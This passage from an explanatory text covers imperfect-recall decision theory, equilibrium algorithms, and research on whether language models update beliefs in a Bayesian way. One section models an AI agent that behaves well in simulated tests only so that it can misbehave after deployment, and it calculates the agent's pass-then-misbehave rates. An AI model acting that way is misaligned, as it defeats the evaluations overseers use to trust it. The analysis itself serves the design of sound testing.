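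The other two combinations are open to a Dutch book. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells the causal halver an even bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening, he sells her another even bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. She considers each bet fair, but she gets −15 + 10 = −5 if the coin lands heads and 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 if it lands tails.

The bookmaker reverses the bets against the evidential thirder. On Sunday she takes a fair bet that wins 25 on heads and loses 25 on tails. At each awakening she is offered a bet that loses 30 on heads and wins 10 on tails. She accepts because she gives heads a probability of 1/3 and counts the winnings from both tails awakenings, so she expects to gain about 3.3 (−30/3 + 2/3 × 20). She also loses 5 in total, whether the coin lands heads or tails.

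A halver can reply that the first of these arguments, which seems to show she is wrong, depends on her decision theory as well as her belief. If she reasons evidentially, she counts both tails bets and refuses the even bet. She can also object that the bookmaker makes her bet twice when she is wrong and only once when she is right, so the loss shows nothing about how likely heads was. This is a reasonable defence of her belief, but Beauty knows how many bets she will face, so she still needs a decision rule that accounts for that number.

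Tewolde and colleagues credit a series of papers by Christopher Hitchcock, Kai Draper and Joel Pust, Briggs, and Oesterheld and Conitzer with working out which belief rule goes with which decision theory. The accepted pairings are causal decision theory with generalised thirding, and evidential decision theory with generalised double halving. The second pairing also resolves the driver's paradox. The driver is certain to reach an exit, so under double halving, arriving at one does not change his beliefs, and the value of adopting y is 4y − 3y², which is still highest at y = 2/3.

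Evidential decision theory is also open to a Dutch book, which Conitzer presented in 2015. Such reasoning can fail, for example, if Beauty wakes in coloured rooms. After heads, the experimenters wake her once, in a red or blue room chosen at random. After tails, they wake her once in each. In the red room, both belief rules now give heads a probability of 1/3. If she takes her choice as evidence only about awakenings that look the same, she counts one loss of 10 after tails and asks for 20, which is correct. If she reasons that she would surely choose the same way in the blue room, she counts a loss of 20 and asks for 40, and the bookmaker can exploit her again. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a choice as evidence only about decisions in the same information set.

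Two runs of a language model with the same weights and the same text in the window have the same probability of each output, as evidential reasoning assumes, but the output drawn in one run has no effect on the draw in the other, as causal reasoning assumes. Putting a run number in the prompt avoids the dispute because it lets the model tell the runs apart, which removes absentmindedness. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the two pairings always agree when there is no absentmindedness.

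### An equilibrium can still be a bad plan

Each pairing leads to its own kind of equilibrium, a strategy that the agent sees no reason to change at any information set it reaches. In a causal equilibrium, the agent expects no gain from changing a single action, while in an evidential equilibrium it expects no gain from changing its behaviour throughout one information set. The best plan overall is always an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one. However, some evidential equilibria are not the best plan, and some causal equilibria are not evidential.

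An example from Tewolde and colleagues shows all three levels. An agent faces up to two decisions that it cannot tell apart, each with the options L, C and R. Choosing R leads to a final choice between X and Y, where the agent no longer knows whether it chose L first. The sequence L, R, X gives a utility of 5, the sequence R, Y gives 1, and every other sequence gives 0.

- The best plan is to choose L or R with equal probability and then X. It produces L followed by R a quarter of the time, so it pays 5/4.
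- Always choosing R and then Y pays 1. This is an evidential equilibrium, because L is useless as long as the agent chooses Y at the end, and X is useless as long as it never chooses L.
- Always choosing C, with X planned for the end, pays nothing. It is still a causal equilibrium, because one L leads only to another C, and one R leads to X without the L that would make it pay.

An agent in the last situation could be consistent and still earn nothing forever. Evidential reasoning would lead it to switch to an even mix of L and R at both decisions, which raises the payoff to 5/4. A developer who chooses the policy before any run begins can look for the best plan directly and needs neither theory.

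### Testing an agent that cannot remember its tests

Testers can make use of absentmindedness. Suppose a tester runs an agent n times in simulation and deploys it once if it behaves well every time. The agent has no memory of earlier runs and cannot tell a simulation from deployment. The tester wants to know how an agent that prefers misconduct would behave.

In the simplest simulation problem in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, the agent gets 10 for misconduct in deployment, 1 for good conduct in deployment, and 0 if the tester catches it misbehaving in a simulation. If the agent always behaves well, all n simulations and the one deployment take place, so the chance that any given run is the real one is 1/(n + 1). A single act of misconduct is then worth 10/(n + 1) on average, while continuing to behave well is worth 1. With nine or more simulations, misconduct is therefore no better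 than good conduct.

With fewer simulations, the tester should expect some misconduct. If the agent behaves well with probability g in each run, its expected payoff is gⁿ × (10 − 9g). This is highest at g = 10n/(9(n + 1)), as long as that number is no more than 1. The tester can then calculate the agent's belief by thirding, along with the risk that remains:

| Simulations | Good conduct per run | Agent's belief that a run is real | Agent passes every test | Agent passes, then misbehaves |
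|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 36% | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 74% | 24% | 55% | 14% |
| 4 | 89% | 16% | 62% | 7% |
| 9 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

With four simulations, the agent's probability of being in the real run is 16% rather than 20%, because an agent that fails early never reaches the real run. Double halving would put it at 12%, but the predicted behavior is the same when each belief is paired with its matching decision theory.

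The tests catch some badly behaved agents before deployment and deter the rest from misconduct. Nine simulations are enough to deter misconduct completely, so the agent passes every test and behaves well in deployment, even though its preferences haven't changed. The tester therefore can't conclude from a perfect record that the agent would behave well if it knew it was no longer in a simulation.

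In the benchmark's own example, the tester simulates with probability 4/5 each time, up to twice, so the number of tests is random. By the same calculation, the agent would behave well about 55% of the time, and the chance that it passes and then misbehaves is about 22%. Always running two simulations would reduce that chance to 14%.

These numbers depend on what the agent wants. If it valued misconduct 100 times as much as good conduct, the tester would need 99 simulations rather than nine. The larger benchmark problems include several kinds of task and several rounds of deployment. An agent might behave well on one kind of task only because it hopes to misbehave on another after deployment, so the tester must analyse the tasks together.

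### How hard is it to find a good plan?

Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard under imperfect recall by turning a well-known hard problem into a game. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." In the game, chance picks one clause, and the agent gives a truth value for each of its three variables. At each step, the agent sees only the name of the current variable. It wins if its answers satisfy the clause.

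With perfect recall this is easy, because the agent remembers its first two answers and can choose the third to fit. Without recall, it has to give the same answer about a variable whichever clause chance has picked. It can be certain of winning only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so finding a perfect plan would solve the original problem. This holds even though the game involves no absentmindedness and only two options per decision. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* notes that approximation is hard too, because it is still NP-hard to tell whether a target payoff is achievable or every plan falls short of it by some fixed margin.

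Causal equilibria are easier to find because standard optimisation methods already search for them. The expected payoff of a behaviour strategy is a polynomial in its probabilities, as in the driver's 4x − 3x². Tewolde and colleagues prove that the causal equilibria are exactly the first-order optima of this polynomial, the points where no small shift in the probabilities raises the payoff in proportion to the size of the shift. Slightly increasing an action's probability affects every visit to the information set, but to a first approximation the total effect is the sum of the effects of changing one visit at a time. Causal reasoning with thirding calculates the average of those single effects.

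An algorithm can therefore find an approximate causal equilibrium by climbing uphill on the polynomial until it stops. The time this takes grows only polynomially in the inverse of the permitted error. Demanding many digits of precision makes the problem hard again, though probably less hard than finding the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find even a good approximation of an evidential equilibrium in general. They ask whether this supports using the causal concept. Causal equilibria are more practical to compute, but they can be worth little to the agent, as the example of the agent that always chooses C shows.

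### Regret matching against gradient descent

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compares algorithms on 61 problems of three kinds. Some are simulation problems like the one above. In others, an agent must find members of hidden groups, such as suitable blood donors, and it remembers the members it has found but forgets every unsuitable candidate it has examined. The rest are randomly generated. The largest problems have more than 20 million nodes.

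Gradient descent, the standard approach, repeatedly moves the probabilities a small step in the direction that increases the payoff fastest. AMSGrad is a variant that adapts its step size. Regret matching comes from game theory and has no step size to set. For each action at an information set, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the strategy it was using. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. The RM+ version resets negative totals to zero after every round. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that looks for the best plan overall, was a further comparison.

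| Algorithm | Problems where it converged | Problems where it found the best value of any algorithm | Average rank for convergence (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |

Regret matching clearly beat ordinary gradient descent. On a simulation problem with about 4 million nodes, RM+, a variant of regret matching, took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45, and both reached the same payoff. AMSGrad was more competitive and converged most often, but the researchers tried 27 settings of it on each problem and reported the fastest, whereas regret matching needed no tuning. AMSGrad also sometimes stopped at a worse plan. On one group-detection problem, it finished in 23 minutes with a payoff of 15.87, while RM+ took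 more than three hours and reached 16.36.

When Gurobi finished, so that the best payoff was known, the other methods usually matched that payoff or came close, and they matched it on every simulation problem. But the paper also constructs problems where they fail badly. With the payoff 16x²(1 − x)², for example, the best choice is x = 1/2, which gives a payoff of 1. Regret matching overshoots on its first step and lands on 0 or 1, where the payoff is zero, and it stays there because the slope is also zero. Gradient descent finds 1/2 if it starts close enough. In another example regret matching succeeds and gradient descent fails, and in a third both can get stuck at almost the worst possible value.

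### Proving that a plan is the best

None of these uphill methods can tell whether a better plan exists somewhere else. Zheng and colleagues address this with sum-of-squares optimisation, which looks for a proof that no plan can exceed a certain payoff. The driver's problem has a very short proof of this kind:

4/3 − (4x − 3x²) = 3(x − 2/3)²

A square is never negative, so the payoff cannot exceed 4/3. It equals 4/3 only when the square is zero, at x = 2/3, so this is the best plan.

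For larger games, a computer searches for the lowest limit it can prove in this way. It starts with simple squares and moves up through levels that allow more complicated ones. Each level is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The limits approach the best payoff as the level rises. Zheng and colleagues show that, for almost all one-player games, a version of the method reaches the best payoff exactly at some finite level. In games without absentmindedness, the level needed is at most one more than the number of information sets. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness result, because the programs grow very quickly from one level to the next. In some games, including the driver's, the first level is enough because of the way the payoff curves downward.

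The researchers also tested the method on random games with three actions at each information set, and compared it with gradient ascent from 100 random starting points per game. Sum-of-squares found and certified the best plan in every reported game. On average, 71% to 88% of the gradient runs reached the same payoff, depending on the size of the game, but in some games only about 1% did. At that rate, 100 independent starts would miss the best plan more than a third of the time, and the output would not show that a better plan existed.

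The time needed to compute the certificates grows quickly with the number of information sets. For payoff polynomials of degree 4, the average time rose from 0.02 seconds with two information sets to about 44 minutes with nine. At degree 6, six information sets already took 28 minutes. Regret matching handled some problems with hundreds of information sets, far more than the largest games in these tests.

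## Do language models update like Bayesians while the record is in front of them?

An agent with the full record in its context window has forgotten nothing, so any fault in its updating lies in how it uses the record. Even then, language models that must answer immediately often depart from Bayes' rule. Recent models that can write out their reasoning before answering come close to following it, at least when the prompt states the relevant probabilities. In games, models also fail to act on information that researchers can extract from their internal states.

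### How training can produce Bayesian prediction

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. This can be enough to produce Bayesian in-context learning, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into the model. In-context learning means learning from the examples in a prompt without any change in the weights.

Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of records from the running example. Half come from reliable opponents and half from coin-flippers, but the records aren't labelled by type. Among records with eight cooperations in ten rounds, the opponent cooperates next in 82.6% of cases. Training penalises the model by the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average penalty on these records is lowest if the model predicts cooperation with probability 0.826.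 A Bayesian who knows the two types and how common they are would make the same prediction.

The model's prior therefore comes from its training data. If nine in ten of the training opponents had been coin-flippers, the same ten moves would justify only a 0.33 probability that the opponent is reliable, rather than 0.82. A model that arrived at 0.33 would still be updating correctly, so a good test has to distinguish an unexpected prior from a faulty update.

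Xie and co-authors developed this idea into a theory in 2021. They studied an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states. If the processes are different enough to tell apart, and certain other assumptions hold, the predictor implicitly infers which process produced the prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that this has not been proven for arbitrary prompts in natural language. It also describes later work by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who found that small models can approximate exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks.

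*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a trained model's error into two parts. The "Bayes gap" is the model's distance from the best possible predictor, and the paper gives an upper bound on it that depends on the number and length of the training prompts. The "posterior variance" is the uncertainty that even the best predictor would have, and it shrinks as the prompt provides more data. The theory gives reason to expect nearly Bayesian prediction on tasks like those in training, but only experiments can show how a general-purpose model handles an unfamiliar opponent.

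### The martingale test

The martingale property also applies to forecasts, so imagining more data does not change a Bayesian's forecast on average. In the running example, the agent's forecast of cooperation after ten rounds is 0.826. Imagining a cooperation raises the forecast for the following round to 0.855, and imagining a defection lowers it to 0.687, but the average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 0.826.

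*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses this property to test language models. In one example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a model to generate the rest. If the forecast shifts on average as the model generates results, the model is treating its own output as evidence.

Falck and colleagues' test applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information. They gave each model a list of observations and had it continue the list many times. They checked whether the average stayed constant along the continuations, and whether the association between two generated values stayed the same however far apart they were. They compared the results with the range expected from a reference Bayesian model.

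| Data | Observations given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 100 | Violations became more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than they seem, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one in 22% of continuations of length 25 and 63% of those of length 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this, so they rely mainly on short continuations. The failures on bell-curve and medical data are stronger evidence. However, all the models are now old, and none reasoned in writing before answering.

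### What do the violations cost?

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early shift mostly disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Fine-tuning the model to be consistent also reduced the shift without making its answers less accurate. But the model's own answers add no information about the question, so this stability doesn't show that it would respond correctly to real evidence.

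Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that a model whose predictions depend on the order of exchangeable data cannot be exactly Bayesian, but they measure how much this matters by the extra log loss the model incurs compared with a Bayesian. Suppose the correct probability of cooperation after ten moves is 0.826, and a model predicts 0.80 when it reads the moves in one order and 0.86 when it reads them in another. The average extra loss is about 0.005 bits per prediction, and almost all of it would disappear if the model averaged its two predictions.

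After 256 observations of zeros and ones, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. The smaller model's probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average. With that much data, counting how often each symbol has appeared would do nearly as well as Bayes' rule, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a frequency counter on shorter records. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than the counter's were, partly because a counter gives zero probability to anything it has not yet seen.

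A small log loss can still matter in a game. If the agent's best reply changes when the probability of cooperation passes 0.83, the two readings of the same record lead to different moves.

### Reasoning, code and Bayesian training

The most direct test gives a model everything it needs to apply Bayes' rule. For *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented a world with eight classes of protein and six experiments. The prompt contained the prior, the probability of each result given each class, and all results so far. After each experiment, the model had to state a probability for every class.

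Five models tested without written reasoning strayed from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian that chose its own experiments did. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and they came close to the exact answer when they used it. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

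In a harder version of the task, the probabilities had no exact formula and required a simulation. Models without access to code correctly identified the need for one but then reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a real simulation and matched the Bayesian benchmark.

The models did less well when they had to supply the likelihoods themselves. In a game of Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues checked whether each model's beliefs followed from its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped here too, but only Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent, and only for up to ten questions. An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent usually has this harder task, since nobody tells it how likely each type is to cooperate.

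The same researchers also found that models gave more coherent probabilities when related questions were in the same conversation. They asked for the probabilities of related events, such as a film reaching different review scores, and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book. When each question came in a separate conversation, violation rates were usually above 50%. Within a single conversation, they fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model can keep its answers consistent with earlier ones if those are in its context, so some of the apparent incoherence across separate conversations comes from not having them.

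Developers can also train a model to imitate a Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. After each round, the model sees which flight the user preferred and can use this to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian, and another on the flights users actually preferred. The Bayesian-trained version agreed with the exact Bayesian 84% of the time and the other version 69%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either version.

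A language model learns more from a Bayesian's imperfect recommendations than from the correct answers, probably because the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed. The Bayesian's recommendation depends only on evidence the model can also read.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested whether the Bayesian-trained model carries a belief forward from round to round or works it out each time from the whole record. They blocked the internal connections that each method would not need. Agreement with the Bayesian fell to 68% when the model could only gather evidence from the whole record at once, and to 56% when it could only update step by step. The model seems to rely more on rereading the record, though this is tentative because both restrictions reduced agreement. If so, dropping old rounds from its context window removes evidence it was still using,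 even if it has already made recommendations based on that evidence.

### Decoded and stated beliefs in three games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B update in games. The prompt always included the full public history.

- In repeated two-action games, the opponent chose each move at random with fixed probabilities. The model had to infer these probabilities or the opponent's type.
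- In a version of poker with three players and 20 cards, it had to infer the other players' cards from their bets.
- In The Chameleon, players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them does not know. The model had to infer who that player was or, if it was that player, what the word was.

The researchers measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training linear probes on its hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while processing the prompt. A linear probe predicts a fact about the game, such as the opponent's type, from a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers fitted the weights on some games and tested them on others.

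The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tasks. The exception was the secret-word task, for which the researchers could not use an ordinary trained probe. Accuracy depended on how many steps the inference required. When the prompt gave each type's probabilities, decoded beliefs identified the type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. That figure fell below 65% when the probabilities also depended on whether a round was blue or red. When the types differed only in their payoffs, the model first had to work out how each type would play, and accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

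*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests the updates themselves by comparing the change in log odds with the log likelihood ratio. In the running example, each cooperation should add 0.59 to the log odds that the opponent is reliable, and each defection should subtract 1.61. The prior doesn't affect these changes, so an unusual prior cannot make a correct update look wrong.

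The correlation between the decoded and the correct updates declined during play, falling below half its initial value by round ten in the repeated games and by the third turn in the other two. Correlation measures the pattern of updates but not their size, so an agent that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also measured the slope, which is 1 for updates of the right size. For Llama in the repeated games, the slope began near 1 and later fell below it, so the model came to react too little to new evidence. With a slope of 0.5 throughout, an agent that saw eight cooperations and two defections would end with a belief of 0.68 instead of 0.82.

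Part of this decline could come from the probe, because each update is the difference between two probe readings, and an error in either reading affects the result. But the correlation also declined for the models' stated beliefs, which involve no probe. These histories were short and fully visible, so the context window did not cause the decline.

At round 15, a probe could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's hidden states most easily and the middle moves least easily. People show similar primacy and recency effects when they recall lists. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early and late and defecting in between. Their evidence concerns how easy the moves are to decode, so it doesn't prove that the middle ones influence the model's choice less. If they do, an agent with a complete log could act somewhat like one with a gap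 in its record.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains certain information in a simple form, but not that the model uses that information or believes anything in the ordinary sense. The probe is trained on correct answers that the model never receives, so the probe might be making an inference that the model has not made.

Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training an equally simple predictor on the game history and rules alone. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's fixed probabilities, which requires little more than counting moves. But it was close to chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the probe's success there must have depended partly on the model's own processing. A probe's failure is less conclusive than its success, because a model could represent a fact in a form that a weighted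 sum cannot detect.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a decoded belief by changing the hidden state and checking whether the model's choice changes as expected. Sobotka and colleagues shifted hidden states towards a different belief about the opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to chance.

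In the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a new belief about the user's preferences into each model and scored whether its recommendation correctly changed or stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained version scored 77% and the version trained on correct answers scored 52%, where chance is 50%. Inserting the belief in the model's last layers had no effect, although a probe could still decode the user's preferences there.

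### The gap between belief and action

In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to each decoded belief and found that it had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and the best replies to its decoded beliefs would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The models also often failed to make the best reply to the beliefs they stated.

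The 95% figure measures how often the models fell short of the best reply, not how much they lost each time. It also doesn't show that they failed to use a sophisticated belief, because simply counting this opponent's past moves would give almost the same estimate as such a belief. Some games required no belief at all, because one action was better whatever the opponent did. In the sample prompt, action B gives the model a payoff of 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's move, while action A gives it 4.2 or 4.4. If payoffs are drawn independently at random, half of all such games have an action like B. When a model picks the other action in one of these games, the fault is in how it chooses, because no belief about the opponent would justify that action.

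One cause was a preference for the letter A. Models usually gave the best reply a high probability when its label was A, but a much lower one when it was B. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning. The newer GPT-5.4 mini mostly closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

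### Reasoning about an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can follow its beliefs sentence by sentence. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always scores higher in a single round but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The model faced five kinds of opponent, two of which respond to its moves. Tit for tat copies the model's last move, and grim trigger cooperates until the model defects once and then defects forever.

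After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers interrupted the model and asked it to identify the opponent and choose a move. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

| Opponent | Correctly identified before reasoning | Correctly identified after reasoning | Probability of best move before reasoning | Probability of best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
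| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's play against every opponent except tit for tat. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate, but the model often misidentified it as an opponent that always defects, and defected in return. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying tit for tat, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

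Some of these errors come from missing evidence, because the model saw only the last ten rounds of each 30-round game. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible moves fit tit for tat, grim trigger and an opponent that always defects equally well, so a Bayesian couldn't use them to tell the three apart. But during the first ten rounds the window contained the whole record, and the model still gave tit for tat an average probability of only 0.56. This average fell to 0.43 in the last ten rounds.

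The model's belief about the opponent usually settled before its choice of move. The belief stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, and 88% of the way through against one that played tit for tat. The move typically settled at 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the chosen move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in belief. This suggests that the belief guides the move, though timing alone cannot prove it.

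The model rarely recognised the random opponent but still played well against it, because it tended to defect when unsure and defection happened to be the best reply. High payoffs are therefore poor evidence that an agent has understood its opponent. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that the model expressed less confusion as a game went on, whether or not its belief was correct, and that it rarely recovered from an early mistake.

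### What "approximately Bayesian" can mean

People who call a model approximately Bayesian may mean that it is coherent, that it is calibrated, or only that its predictions improve with more data. In the running example, an agent can have any one of these properties and still learn badly:

- **Coherent:** an agent whose belief stays at 0.5 forever is coherent, but it never learns anything.
- **Calibrated:** an agent that predicts cooperation with probability 0.7 in every round will be right about the overall frequency, since half of its opponents cooperate 90% of the time and half 50%. It never finds out which kind it is facing.
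- **Better with more data:** an agent that predicts the observed frequency of cooperation will eventually be accurate. But if the opponent defects in the first round, it gives cooperation no chance in the second, while a Bayesian gives it 0.57.

Theorems about Bayesian players need more than any one of these properties. Kang's convergence theorem, for example, assumes that players update by Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues' results support that assumption for a reasoning model with a short record and known probabilities. In games where the model has to work out how each type of opponent would behave, the evidence supports the weaker claim that its early updates are roughly right. Predicting what the model will do also requires testing separately whether it acts on its beliefs.

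## When can a recent window or a summary replace the full record?

An agent can do without the full record if something shorter would lead it to the same predictions and the same best actions. In the running example, it is enough to know how many times the opponent has cooperated and how many times it has defected. A window of recent rounds usually isn't enough, and a summary in a language model's own words may or may not be.

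### Two conditions for a sufficient summary

Control theorists study this question in partially observed decision problems, where an agent acts repeatedly in an environment whose state it sees only in part. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define what they call an information state, which has nothing to do with information sets and is in effect a sufficient summary. In its most practical form, the definition has two conditions:

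- **Prediction:** for any action the agent might take next, the summary gives the same expected payoff and the same probabilities for the next observation as the full record.
- **Update:** the agent can work out its next summary from the current one, its action and the new observation, without going back to the record.

They prove that an agent that plans with such a summary does as well as one that plans with the full record.

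The two counts meet both conditions. They determine the belief of 0.82 and the forecast of 0.826, and after each round the agent only has to add one to the right count. The belief of 0.82 also meets both conditions, since the agent can update it by multiplying its odds by 1.8 or 0.2. However, a belief depends on the agent's model of its environment, as Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. If the agent later learns that coin-flippers actually cooperate 60% of the time, it can recompute its belief as 0.62 from the counts, but not from the 0.82 alone.

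A summary can give the right forecast for the next move and still fail the update condition. Suppose there is also a third type, which cooperates with probability 0.7, and the summary contains only the forecast "cooperates with probability 0.7". An agent that is sure it faces the third type would write this summary, and so would an agent split evenly between the other two types. After another cooperation, the first agent's forecast should stay at 0.7 and the second's should rise to 0.76, but an agent that has only the summary can't tell which update to make.

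A sufficient summary can leave out much of the record. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine whose wear can be seen only by inspecting it. Someone deciding when to inspect it needs to know only the machine's state after the last inspection and the time since then.

### An opponent that reacts to the last move

Counts are not enough when the order of moves carries information. Suppose a copier replaces the reliable type. The copier repeats the agent's previous move with probability 0.9 and otherwise plays the other move. The coin-flipper is unchanged, and both types toss a fair coin in round one. Suppose the agent plays C, D, C, D.

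| Opponent's moves in rounds 2 to 4 | Cooperations | Matches with the agent's previous move | Belief that it is the copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, C | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.85 |
| C, C, D | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.07 |

The same counts lead to nearly opposite beliefs. A sufficient summary must now include the number of matches, the number of mismatches and, for the forecast, the agent's own last move. After C, D, C the agent expects cooperation with probability only 0.16, because it defected in round four. If it had cooperated in that round, the probability would be 0.84.

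The designer of the summary therefore needs some idea of which opponents are possible. The summary "it cooperated twice and defected once" keeps all the useful information if the opponent is one of the original two types, but loses almost all of it if the opponent is a copier.

### When a recent window is enough

A window of fixed length always meets the update condition, because the agent can add the newest round and drop the oldest. But it usually fails the prediction condition. Suppose the opponent cooperates in eight of ten rounds, and its last three moves are cooperate, cooperate, defect. An agent that sees only those three moves has odds of 1.8² × 0.2 = 0.65, or a belief of 0.39, while an agent with the full record has a belief of 0.82. The opponent's type never changes, so its move in round one is still just as informative in round ten.

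Old evidence becomes less relevant over time if the opponent can change type. Suppose it switches type with probability 0.3 after every round and defected in rounds three and ten. After round ten, the full record gives a belief of 0.22 and the three-round window gives 0.21. Control theorists call this effect filter stability, meaning that the belief gradually stops depending on where it started. Sinha and Mahajan mention approximation results for windows that draw on this idea.

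When the window is not sufficient, the agent lacks perfect recall, which changes how it should act. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent moves along a row of cells and sees only each cell's colour. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one gives −1 and sends it back to the start. The right actions follow an irregular pattern that the colours don't reveal. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, an agent that knows the step number can follow a fixed list of actions and earn 10 in total. The best rule that maps colours to actions in the same way at every step earns about 4.

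In another example, the agent sees nothing, and the best rule that stays fixed over time picks one of two actions with probability 0.39, much as the absentminded driver does best by randomising. Sinha and Mahajan prove that an agent whose rule can vary with time never needs to randomise. Adding a step number to the prompt is again an easy fix, since it lets the rule vary with time.

### What an approximate summary can cost

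Most useful summaries only come close to sufficiency, and Subramanian and colleagues bound the payoff this can cost. Let ε be the largest error in the expected payoff that the summary gives for a round, and δ the largest error in its prediction of the next summary. Over T rounds, the agent loses at most

2 × (ε₁ + … + ε_T + ρ₂δ₁ + … + ρ_Tδ_{T−1})

compared with the best plan for the full record. Here ρ measures how much is at stake in the remaining rounds. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ is half the gap between the best and worst values the agent could expect from that round on.

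Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 per round, every ε is 0.01, and every forecast of the opponent's move is within half a percentage point, so that δ is also 0.01. Over 10 rounds the bound is 0.65 out of a possible 10. Over 100 rounds it is 51.5 out of a possible 100, which is too loose to be much use. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds because an early wrong prediction can affect every later round.

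The bound covers the worst case, so actual losses may be far smaller. But it requires the errors to be small for every possible record, not just on average. The three-round window above forecasts cooperation with probability 0.66 where the full record gives 0.83, so its δ is at least 0.34, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

### Counting the same evidence twice

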